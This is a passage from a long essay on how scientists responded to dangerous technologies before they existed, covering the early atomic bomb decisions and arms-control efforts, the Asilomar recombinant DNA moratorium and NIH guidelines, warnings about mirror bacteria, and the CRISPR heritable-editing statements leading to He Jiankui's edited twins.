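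Briggs moved slowly, but he had little reason to hurry. Even Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939, according to the Department of Energy's history *Manhattan Project* (2010). Nobody could tell Briggs's committee how large a bomb would be, what it would cost or when it might be ready.

### A pound of uranium-235

The only published estimate of a bomb's size was discouraging. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot's, had put the critical mass of uranium at 44 tons, or 13 under better conditions. Otto Frisch had since joined Peierls in Birmingham. Around February 1940, according to Reed (2025) in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch asked what would happen if someone had a large piece of pure uranium-235. The two men put rough numbers into Peierls's formula for the critical mass and got about 600 grams.

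In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) told the British government that about a pound of uranium-235 would make a bomb as powerful as 1,000 tons of dynamite, probably enough to destroy the centre of a big city. They judged the cost "certainly not prohibitive" and estimated that separating enough of the isotope would take several months at best.

The modern value of the critical mass is about 46 kilograms, more than 75 times Frisch and Peierls's figure. Reed attributes the error to their overestimate of the fission cross section, a measure of how readily a neutron splits a nucleus, but he still calls their analysis fundamentally sound in *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024). The error mattered less than its size suggests, because an aeroplane could carry 46 kilograms of metal but not Perrin's 13 tons.

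Frisch and Peierls named the critical size as the one real uncertainty and said that separating a small amount of uranium-235 could settle it. They rejected waiting for evidence that Germany had the bomb, because by then it would be too late to start.

Frisch and Peierls expected a bomb to kill many civilians through radioactive material carried on the wind, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". But no shelter could protect the population on a large scale, so they thought the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of a British one. They therefore recommended making the bomb, even though they doubted whether Britain could use it.

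Mark Oliphant, who headed Frisch and Peierls's department, passed their memorandum to Henry Tizard, who ran the government's committee on air warfare. Tizard had the physicist George Thomson convene a group to investigate. The group was later codenamed the MAUD Committee. The two men could not join it because they were refugees, but Thomson made them consultants.

### The British report in Washington

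In July 1941 the MAUD Committee reported that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb and that the first bomb could be ready in about two years. It estimated that a plant able to make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. Ord calculates that the American plants for separating uranium-235 eventually cost more than forty times as much.

A US National Academy of Sciences committee under Arthur Compton had just produced a more sober forecast. In May 1941 it told Vannevar Bush, who by then directed the government's defence research, that a bomb would certainly not come before 1945. The committee was right about the date but had the wrong kind of bomb in mind. Bush was disappointed because he wanted evidence that uranium research would be useful in a war that might start soon. The British told him a bomb could be ready in 1943, and this date helped to persuade him even though it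 was wrong.

Bush and his deputy James Conant had a draft of the MAUD report in July, according to the Department of Energy, and Smyth agrees that they saw one informally that summer. The official copy reached Conant on 3 October. Oliphant therefore cannot have been the first to tell Bush what the British thought, and the usual account is only partly right. In that account, which Ord gives and Wellerstein told Grace in much the same form, Briggs filed the report away without showing it to his scientists, until Oliphant flew over to ask why nobody had replied. Oliphant did reach the physicists, above all Ernest Lawrence, and in September Lawrence and Compton pressed Conant for another review. That same month John Cairncross, a Soviet spy in London, sent Moscow a summary of the report, perhaps slightly before American scientists heard of its contents.

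On 9 October Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to move as fast as possible but to come back before building any production plant. Compton's third report, in November, broadly confirmed those findings. In January 1942 Roosevelt returned it with a handwritten "OK" and advice that Bush keep it in his own safe.

The estimates that Bush and Roosevelt had to go on changed a good deal in under three years:

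| Estimate | Critical mass of uranium-235 | Cost | First bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | about 0.6 kg | "not prohibitive" | no date |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | 10 kg | $20 million for a plant | about 1943 |
| Compton's committee, November 1941 | 2 to 100 kg | $50–100 million to separate the isotope | no date |
| Bush, December 1942 | no single figure | $400 million | first half of 1945 |
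| Outcome | about 46 kg | about $2 billion | July 1945 |

Sources differ on how much Bush expected the project to cost in December 1942. Wellerstein gives $400 million, while the Department of Energy says that Bush's report itemised $500 million. In *Present Status and Future Program*, Bush (1942) asked Roosevelt to seek at least $315 million from Congress early in 1943. The project cost five times what Bush expected if Wellerstein's figure is right, and four times if the Department of Energy's is.

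The government seems to have committed little money to uranium research before 1942. By November 1941 it had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000, while a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million. Ord puts total spending up to September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge, at $15 million, so most of that probably came after the United States entered the war. Over the next three years the programme spent $1.8 billion.

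On 1 December 1942, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building a plant that depended on a chain reaction, before anyone had sustained one. Fermi's reactor in Chicago did so the next day, and Roosevelt approved the full programme on 28 December.

In *The Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein emphasises how few people made the American decision to pursue a bomb. Bush informed Roosevelt, who apparently consulted no outside body, and Wellerstein finds it easy to imagine a larger group delaying or refusing. In early 1942 the German army considered the same question and judged a bomb feasible, but too slow and too expensive for a war it expected to win soon. German physicists had estimated the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb more accurately than Frisch and Peierls had in Britain, yet the German government built less. Governments acted on whether a bomb looked possible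 during the war, and the British error helped make it look possible.

### Whether the Einstein letter mattered

In an interview with Grace, Wellerstein disputed the view, common in popular accounts, that Einstein's letter to Roosevelt led to the Manhattan Project. The Library of Congress says that it did, and the FDR Library says that the action Roosevelt ordered "would evolve into the Manhattan Project". Sachs already knew about fission and used the letter to get Roosevelt's attention. The resulting committee paid for experiments on whether a bomb or a reactor was feasible, and by about 1941 the Americans had concluded that bombs were probably too difficult. The push to build one came from Britain. Wellerstein thinks that without the letter, some other part of the government, perhaps the Naval Research Laboratory, would have set up a similar committee, and the bomb would have come at about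 the same time.

Some of the disagreement is about what "Manhattan Project" means. Wellerstein uses the term for the production programme that began in late 1942. He notes that officials sometimes preferred to stress its continuity with the earlier research, because fear of Hitler, which had motivated that research, was easier to defend. But there are also substantive reasons to see the two as continuous. The Department of Energy holds that no single decision created the project and that Roosevelt's approval in 1942 followed from a series of smaller steps going back to 1939. The first $6,000 also went towards the graphite measurements that led to Fermi's reactor. Wellerstein concedes that the committee may have kept some physicists working on uranium who would otherwise have moved to different war work.

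The spending record supports Wellerstein's view that the letter did not begin a crash programme, since it led to only $300,000 of projects in two years. The letter may have delayed the work by putting Briggs in charge, although nobody can say who would have had the job otherwise. Wellerstein's stronger claim, that the date of the bomb would hardly have changed without the letter, is speculative, as he says himself.

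### Preparing for the arms race

At his meeting with Bush in October 1941, Roosevelt also decided who would think about the consequences. Bush mentioned that British scientists advised their government on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt did not want scientists to do this in the United States, and he reserved policy for a small group: himself, the vice-president, the secretary of war, the army chief of staff, Bush and Conant. According to Ord, Bush then told the atomic scientists not to consider or suggest policy. Ord thinks this was a big mistake, because the politicians spent so little time on the subject.

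Nobody had agreed on the conditions for stopping the Manhattan Project. By late 1944 its officials were more or less convinced that Germany posed no atomic threat, but work continued, with Japan as the target. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes a March 1945 note in which General Leslie Groves, the project's director, wrote that Germany's defeat "would not remove the necessity for going ahead". Few people at Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bomb, questioned whether to continue. Richard Feynman later said that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined.

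Niels Bohr had started working on the post-war problem in 1944. He wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, as a first step towards international control and avoiding an arms race. Roosevelt listened sympathetically, but Churchill angrily rejected the idea. In September the two leaders signed a note that turned it down and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Einstein suggested to Bohr that they write to leading scientists in other countries, but Bohr would not break wartime security. Ord thinks that, in retrospect, Bohr's plan had little downside, because Soviet spies had already passed on many of the secrets. Churchill didn't know that, and it is unclear whether Stalin would have responded to the offer.

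Szilard tried to reach Roosevelt again in March 1945, with a memorandum on the long-term danger and another letter from Einstein. Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, met Szilard instead and thought the bomb would make the Soviet Union "more manageable".

At the University of Chicago, a committee led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard and Glenn Seaborg wrote the fullest statement of the case. The Franck Report, dated 11 June 1945, recommended showing the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place. It predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and spoil the chance of an agreement to control such weapons. But the Interim Committee, which advised the secretary of war on the bomb, had already agreed on 1 June that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible. Compton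 apparently hadn't told his Chicago colleagues that the Interim Committee would advise on the bomb's use. A panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton took four days to answer that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Szilard and 69 others signed a petition to President Truman in July, but it never reached him.

Some influential scientists were just as worried about an arms race. Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer all foresaw one, but they thought a horrifying first use would do more than a demonstration to frighten governments into an agreement. In September 1945 Bush urged Truman to share scientific knowledge with the Soviet Union. He answered the objection that this would give away "the gun on our hip" by saying that the gun had no powder in it, because the United States could not use it in negotiations.

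For a time, international control of nuclear work had wide support, including among military men. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere and inspect for violations, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed first, and it would not give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan, but the Soviet Union, whose agreement was needed most, abstained, as did Poland. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

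### Why the weapon and not the agreement

In a report on Szilard, Bohr and their colleagues, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude that the only reliable way to affect a decision is to be the person who makes it. Prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to leaders are not enough. Bohr is their strongest example, because he had all four and still failed.

Their thesis explains the summer of 1945 better than it explains 1946. Bush had about as much power over the bomb as any scientist could have, and he wanted international control too. That became American policy by 1946, but it failed because an agreement also needed Stalin's consent, whereas Roosevelt could approve the bomb alone. The 1939 pact to withhold publication had the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it also depended on other parties' consent.

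The scientists also persuaded governments more easily when they offered something governments already wanted. Frisch and Peierls offered a weapon in wartime. Bohr and Franck asked leaders to give up an advantage they had just paid $2 billion for, in return for safety from bombs that no other country yet had. Byrnes told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money.

Many of the physicists did not turn their attention to the arms race until 1944, five years into work on the bomb. The Army then ordered the younger ones in Chicago to discuss it only in twos and threes. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer discouraged such discussion on the grounds that it was a matter for political authorities, though he was advising those authorities himself. The Franck Report had a section on methods of control, but no government had spent nearly as much on inspection as on separating uranium.

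Ord suggests that Roosevelt should have commissioned written advice from the scientists without promising to follow it, as the US government did with the RAND Corporation during the Cold War. That might have put the Franck Report's arguments in front of officials before they had settled on using the bomb, but it would not have given Stalin a reason to accept inspectors.

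## Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria: biologists who acted before a demonstration

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments. This was a bigger request than in 1939, when Szilard's friends asked physicists to hold back their papers but not to stop their research. Joliot's group refused the 1939 request. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every laboratory complied with the one in 1974.

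The experiments used recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. A bacterium that takes up such a molecule copies it whenever it divides, and may make the protein the new gene codes for. Drug companies now produce insulin this way. In the early 1970s, biologists worried that an altered bacterium might make a toxin, resist antibiotics or carry cancer genes into people's intestines.

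### The experiment Berg gave up

In November 1969, Peter Lobban, a biochemistry graduate student at Stanford, described a use for recombinant DNA in his doctoral proposal. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Lobban wanted to join genes from different species and have bacteria produce substances such as human hormones. Nobody had yet spliced DNA from two species together.

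A year later Janet Mertz joined Paul Berg's laboratory in the same department. Her project was to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and some biologists feared that it might cause cancer in people. In June 1971 Mertz described her plan to a summer class at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the class, telephoned Berg to object. Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Berg dismissed the worry at first, then talked to friends and colleagues and abandoned the experiment a few months later. In the National Library of Medicine's version, Berg had never meant to put the virus genes into bacteria, but Mertz had told the class that she intended to do exactly that.

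Mertz became more cautious than Berg. After finding a much easier way to join pieces of DNA, she used it in June 1972 to make molecules that *E. coli* could in theory have copied. At a meeting that August, someone asked whether she had tried to get the bacteria to copy them, and she said she had destroyed the molecules in a steam steriliser.

Her restraint did not hold the field back for long. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, spliced bacterial DNA and got *E. coli* to copy it. By October they and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had done the same with a frog gene. Yi argues that the pause in Berg's laboratory gave Cohen and Boyer their opening. The capability arrived about two years after Pollack's telephone call and more than a year before the moratorium. At the time of the moratorium in 1974, nobody had yet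 shown that the technique could hurt anyone.

### The Berg letter

Cohen wanted to keep the result quiet until they published it, but Boyer announced it at a conference in June 1973. Some participants were alarmed at how easy the method was, and the group voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy turned to Berg, who had organised a meeting that January on the dangers of working with tumour viruses. Berg had said there that scientists who did not try to define the hazards were playing "Russian roulette" with other people's health as well as their own. Francis Black of Yale disagreed, and thought even five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives that cancer research would save.

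In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists to defer experiments that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have, and experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They urged caution with other animal DNA but did not ask anyone to stop using it. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, to appoint an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

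The request was easy to accept for several reasons. It covered a short list of experiments and would lapse once someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to contain them. Cohen and Boyer signed it, although they were among the people best placed to do the experiments. It also clearly had the backing of prominent scientists, since the letter came from an Academy committee whose members included James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. In 1939, by contrast, the French had mistakenly thought the plan for secrecy was the idea of two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group.

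### Matching the precautions to the risk

About 150 scientists, 16 journalists and a few lawyers met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to end the moratorium. Alexander Capron, who was there, remembers scientists queuing at a payphone to tell colleagues about the latest advances, according to Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025). The lawyers warned the scientists that if they did not take the lead in being careful, less sympathetic people would step in.

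The participants agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* has one main principle, which is that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Its authors conceded that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They therefore started strict and expected to adjust the rules as evidence came in. They described four levels of containment:

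| Level | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking |
| Low | DNA from cold-blooded animals, in the safest available host | No sucking liquids up pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | DNA from mammals and birds, in a weakened host | Gloves, filters, air pressure below that outside |
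| High | Work that could create a severely dangerous organism | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste |

The participants ranked DNA from mammals and birds as riskier than DNA from fish and frogs because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Scientists could also reduce the risk with biological containment, using bacteria and carrier DNA that did badly outside a laboratory. Physical and biological containment were partly interchangeable, so a researcher working with well-understood virus genes would need a moderate-risk laboratory at first but could move to a low-risk one when safer hosts became available. The participants thought a few experiments were too dangerous for any existing precautions, including any with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes, and they asked everyone to postpone them.

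NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, and they were stricter than what the scientists had proposed, according to the abstract of *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They kept four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and added three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3, named after the laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12. At EK1, scientists could use the ordinary strain, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel. At EK2, they had to use a strain weakened so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required feeding the bacteria to animals to check this. The guidelines set a physical and a biological level for each type of experiment.

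Donald Fredrickson had been NIH's director for only a few months when he took charge of the guidelines, and he had barely heard of the enzymes that cut DNA. He insisted on a public hearing, which many of the scientists resented. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he recalls that by the spring of 1976 the voluntary agreements from Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists". Self-governance had lasted less than two years, and to last longer it needed a funder who could withhold money. At first the guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding. Other federal agencies then adopted them for the work they funded, and most companies followed them voluntarily. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research. None passed, though some cities and states made their own rules. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler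 (2025) argues that the local rules around Boston helped the biotechnology industry there to operate.

### Loosening the rules

Fredrickson thought the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. But NIH had issued them without any procedure for changing them, and by then environmental groups, lawyers and two lawsuits had made every change contentious. The rules barely changed until January 1979, when NIH introduced a version that allowed regular amendment.

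NIH then loosened the guidelines quickly, as Johnson (1982) describes in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment requirements for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the host in about 80 per cent of all studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain altogether. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped to organise Asilomar, proposed in 1981 to make the whole code voluntary. In February 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 instead for a version that stayed compulsory at institutions with NIH money, which must still comply today.

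The exemption for K-12 came seven years after the Berg letter, and the voluntary moratorium accounts for only the first seven months. Most of the unnecessary delay came from rules that nobody could easily amend. Researchers did not always follow these rules, and Yi mentions that some at the University of California, San Francisco, broke them in the race to clone the insulin gene.

### Objections to Asilomar

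Watson later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", as quoted in the history-of-science magazine Distillations. The engineered plagues never appeared. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, agree that the fears "appear to have been greatly overstated", yet they call the episode a remarkable success. Both judgements can be right, because the biologists of 1975 wrote in their own statement that the hazards might turn out smaller than they suspected, and they could hardly have learned this without doing the experiments. Fredrickson likewise concluded that uncertainty about a risk is a good reason for caution.

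Some of the error was avoidable, though. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists had not brought in more experts on infection, who understood how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. Scientists who worked on plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria exchange, had a similar complaint. One of them, Stanley Falkow, recalled that virologists dominated the planning while people who worked with bacteria got the toughest prohibitions.

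Other critics think the meeting's subject was too narrow. Baltimore announced at the opening session that participants would not discuss military uses or the genetic engineering of humans. The planners had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and who controls research, but Yi reports that they did not invite him. The historian Charles Weiner wrote that Asilomar dealt with "the means, not the ends", and GMWatch (2025), which campaigns against genetically modified food, has taken up his remark.

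Leaving out weapons looks worse in hindsight than it did then. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development of such weapons, came into force a month after the meeting. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were part of it, according to Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. In 1982 NIH's committee decided against adding a ban on weapons work to the guidelines because it thought the convention's ban was broad enough. This was optimistic, because the convention had no means of inspection. Still, laboratory rules that depended on American research grants probably could not have restrained a secret Soviet programme.

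Cobb points out that the narrow agenda also had an advantage, because the meeting had one limited aim that a vote could settle. Discussions of eugenics or of who should own genes would not have produced a table of precautions in four days.

The complaint that scientists sat in judgement on their own work is harder to answer. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the letter, Stanford applied for a patent on their technique. Berg was horrified to learn of it shortly before Asilomar. Cobb thinks that if the news had spread in time, the effort at self-governance would have looked like a get-rich-quick scheme. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that such self-regulation protects scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually breeds distrust. The political scientist Shobita Parthasarathy has suggested that it made scientists less able to take the public's concerns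 seriously, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025).

Michael Imperiale told a reporter that gathering the experts in one room at Asilomar was appropriate when so few people could do the work. He no longer thinks that researchers alone should decide. Because his defense depends on how few people could do the work then, it gives less support to later scientists, including gene-editing researchers, who have held up Asilomar as a model.

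### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss what biologists should worry about now. Before the meeting ended, some critics challenged the democratic legitimacy of anything it might propose, in an open statement carried in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025).

The organisers had tried to meet that criticism by inviting social scientists, activists, members of Indigenous groups and many young researchers. This breadth made the result less definite. The participants produced 27 "entreaties" rather than one set of rules, and chose that word because it commits nobody to every detail. Each entreaty needed the support of about 30 people, a tenth of those present. Cobb, who took part, noticed that nobody debated human genetic engineering, although this time no chairman had ruled it out.

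Several speakers doubted that the 1975 remedy would still work. Imperiale pointed out that the tools have become cheap and widely available. John Marken of Caltech described plans for bacteria that would live in concrete and repair its cracks, and containment levels don't help when people intend to release the organism.

### Mirror bacteria

One of the participants, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had come to talk about mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be turned to match the other. Life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each molecule, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed.

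Handedness matters because molecules in living things interact by fitting together, much as a glove fits only one hand. Immune systems detect many invaders by binding to particular molecules on them, and use enzymes to break them down. These defences might work badly or not at all against a mirror bacterium. The viruses that infect bacteria, and the single-celled creatures that eat them, would have similar trouble. The bacterium would also be at a disadvantage, since much of the food around it would have the wrong handedness. Its ability to grow and spread would depend partly on how well it could live on simple nutrients that have no handedness.

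In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues concluded that, given the dangers, nobody should create mirror bacteria or other mirror organisms, and funders should not pay for attempts. According to McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the accompanying technical report of some 300 pages describes how such organisms could spread across the world, infect people fatally and drive vulnerable plants and animals extinct.

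The 38 signers included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, the genome researcher Craig Venter, and Drew Endy, who helped organise the anniversary meeting. Two of them wrote in the online magazine Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology. They put the capability 10 to 30 years away. Szostak was vaguer, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps prove hard.

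If those estimates are right, the biologists acted further in advance than scientists in almost any other case on record. Szilard had his idea twelve years before the first atomic explosion, and Pollack objected two years before Cohen and Boyer's experiment. The biologists could act so early partly because they had little to give up. No company sold mirror bacteria, and nobody would gain much from making them first, because their maker would have no better immunity than anyone else. Physicists in 1939, by contrast, thought that stopping would leave Germany with a bomb. The warning about mirror bacteria also came from people who could have built them, as the 1974 warning had come from people who could have done the work in question, so it was hard to dismiss as coming from outsiders who misunderstood the science.

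The remedy proposed in 2024 is much more severe than the one at Asilomar, however. Berg's colleagues wanted a pause until they had worked out precautions, whereas the signers of 2024 did not want anyone to build the organism at all. Sydney Brenner, one of Asilomar's organisers, gave a reason for such severity before the 1975 meeting, when he warned that in biology "accidents are self-replicating and could also be contagious". The dangers of the altered *E. coli* of the 1970s turned out to be minimal, so its escape would probably have done little harm, but the escape of a mirror bacterium might be impossible to reverse.

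### From the warning to late 2026

One of the 2025 meeting's five themes was synthetic cells and mirror life. Participants discussed whether to ban the research or try to govern it, and some endorsed an entreaty rejecting the idea that mirror life is inevitable. By then the international scientific community had taken up the subject, according to *Alerte à la biologie miroir* in France's CNRS Le journal. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, another signer, said in 2025 that pretty much everyone agreed that creating mirror life was "a very, very bad idea".

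Agreement about the organism has not settled what to do about the research that leads up to it. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) finds that prevention is proving harder than one might expect. Mirror versions of single molecules are not alive and cannot multiply, and they may be useful as medicines. A rule against finished organisms would allow work on these molecules but might not apply until a laboratory was one step from success. A rule against the earlier steps would give more warning but would restrict chemistry that is harmless in itself. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) includes both researchers who want to ban the work outright and others who would only restrict it heavily.

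Sceptics can point to recombinant DNA, where eminent biologists also feared a new kind of organism and were wrong. Nobody has a mirror bacterium to test, so the danger is inferred from how ordinary immune systems and bacteria behave. These are fair reasons to doubt the more extreme forecasts, but weaker reasons to build the organism. In the 1970s biologists had strong reasons to go ahead, including insulin production, and could find out step by step whether they had been too cautious. Most of the expected benefits of mirror biology come from the molecules, which researchers can study without a living mirror cell.

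Calls for limits continued through the autumn of 2026. Life.ru's *В «зеркальной жизни» увидели риск появления существ, способных убить всё живое* (2026) reported that *The Economist* had argued for restricting the technology before it exists. In the same month, Kommersant's *Опасность зеркальной жизни?* (2026) reported that scientists were urging one another not to make mirror bacteria. In November, Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (2026) described a proposed way to detect mirror organisms. A ban would be hard to enforce without one.

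Neither the *Science* article nor the entreaty binds anyone, even the people who signed them. A funder could make the recommendation a condition of its grants, as NIH did with the Asilomar rules in 1976, but that would bind only the scientists it funds. The Biological Weapons Convention binds its 188 member states, and would forbid them to develop a mirror bacterium as a weapon, by the reasoning that NIH's committee applied to recombinant DNA in 1982. But the convention still has no inspection system, and it would not stop a scientist who wanted to build a mirror bacterium out of curiosity.

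## Heritable gene editing: warnings from 2015 and the births of 2018

Like the biologists who warned about mirror bacteria, the scientists who asked in 2015 that nobody make a baby from a genetically edited embryo could not stop anyone who disagreed with them. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. By then he had spoken at a meeting that leaders of the field had organised, and about sixty people outside his study knew or suspected what he was doing.

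The tool he used, CRISPR, changes DNA at a chosen place. A short piece of RNA that matches the target sequence guides an enzyme to it, and the enzyme cuts both strands of the DNA. When the cell repairs the break, it may make a mistake that disables the gene, or it may copy in a replacement supplied by the scientist. Doctors already use CRISPR on patients' blood and liver cells, and patients don't pass those changes to their children. An edit to an egg, a sperm or a very early embryo can reach every cell of the resulting person, including that person's eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it. This is called heritable or germline editing.

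### From the method to human embryos

Jennifer Doudna's laboratory in Berkeley published the CRISPR method in June 2012. Other groups used it to edit mice in 2013 and monkeys by early 2014. In April 2015, less than three years after the Berkeley paper, a team in Guangzhou reported editing human embryos, choosing ones that could not have developed into babies. Doudna later said heritable editing became inevitable once somebody started using CRISPR on human embryos, according to *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*, Science's 2019 investigation of the He Jiankui case.

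In 2015, scientists who wanted to edit embryos lacked only a way to check their work, whereas nobody could build an atomic bomb until someone found a reaction that released extra neutrons. CRISPR sometimes cuts in the wrong place, and it often edits only some of an embryo's cells, which is called mosaicism. A clinic can remove only a few cells for testing without destroying the embryo, so a good result from those cells is weak evidence about the rest. As Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains, this problem is still unsolved. It makes heritable editing dangerous for the child, but it does not prevent a competent fertility laboratory from trying.

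### Three statements, 2015 to 2017

In January 2015 Doudna brought a small group together in Napa, California, to discuss what to do. It included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar forty years earlier. An article in *Science* followed in March, a month before the Guangzhou paper. The article, quoted in Greely's *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR’d Babies?* (2019), aimed to "strongly discourage" attempts to make edited babies, even in countries whose laws might permit them, while "scientific and governmental organizations" discussed the implications. It did not specify who would decide when the discussion was finished.

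In December 2015 the organisers of the first international summit on human gene editing wrote that it would be "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use" until researchers had resolved "the relevant safety and efficacy issues" and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

A regulator could at least try to judge the first condition, but it is hard to see how anyone could judge the second. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey of twenty countries, majorities in every country favoured using gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would otherwise have. Majorities in sixteen of those countries also thought that scientific research on gene editing was a misuse of technology. Investors and entrepreneurs have since cited the first result as evidence of public support.

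The third statement came in February 2017 from a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Its members concluded that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria, and they wanted broad public participation before anyone approved a trial. They admitted that the criteria were "necessarily vague" because societies and doctors would interpret them differently. They left regulation to each country and to "voluntary self-regulation pursuant to professional guidelines".

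None of the three groups named a body that would decide when its conditions were met. The Academies committee came closest by pointing to national governments, but that helped only where a government had binding rules. None of the groups said what would happen to a scientist who went ahead anyway. The US National Institutes of Health could withdraw a grant from a laboratory that broke its recombinant DNA guidelines, but the three groups had no sanction beyond withdrawing their approval.

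### A scientist who thought he had complied

He Jiankui studied in the United States, at Rice University and then Stanford, before going home to Shenzhen in 2012 with generous public funding. Early in 2017, Doudna and William Hurlbut, a bioethicist at Stanford, invited him to a small meeting in California on the ethics of gene editing, where he said in a talk that editing reproductive cells before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible behavior". Five weeks later, he applied to a Shenzhen hospital's ethics committee for permission to edit embryos and implant them.

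He Jiankui targeted the gene for CCR5, a protein on immune cells that HIV uses to enter them. Some people are born with a version of the gene that lacks 32 letters of DNA, and they resist infection. He recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. Drugs already controlled the men's infections, and the team washed the sperm to remove the virus, so the children were in no danger of catching it from their fathers at conception. The only possible benefit of the edit was protection against HIV infection later in life.

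The twins may not have got even that protection. According to *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021), neither girl has the natural 32-letter deletion, and the procedure also changed their DNA in unintended places. He Jiankui himself said that one girl had an edit in only one of her two copies of the gene and would not be protected.

Two days before He Jiankui was due to present the work at the second international summit, in Hong Kong, the organisers questioned him over dinner. Alta Charo, a lawyer and bioethicist who had helped write the 2017 report, asked whether he understood its principles. "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria," he answered.

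Begley (2019), in *For Rules on Creating 'CRISPR babies' from Edited Embryos*, lists some of the rules. One limited editing to genes "convincingly demonstrated" to cause the disease, but a normal CCR5 gene does not cause HIV infection. Another called for credible animal studies, and He Jiankui had at least presented work on mice and monkeys. A third called for reliable oversight. His application carried the signatures of seven committee members, and the committee's chairman had once been a director of his company. The hospital later said that it suspected forgery and that the committee had not met to discuss the application.

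He Jiankui's work fell far short of the committee's criteria, and Richard Hynes, who co-chaired the committee, was shocked by his claim to have met them. But no one had been assigned to apply the criteria, so a researcher could decide for himself that his work met them.

### The people who knew

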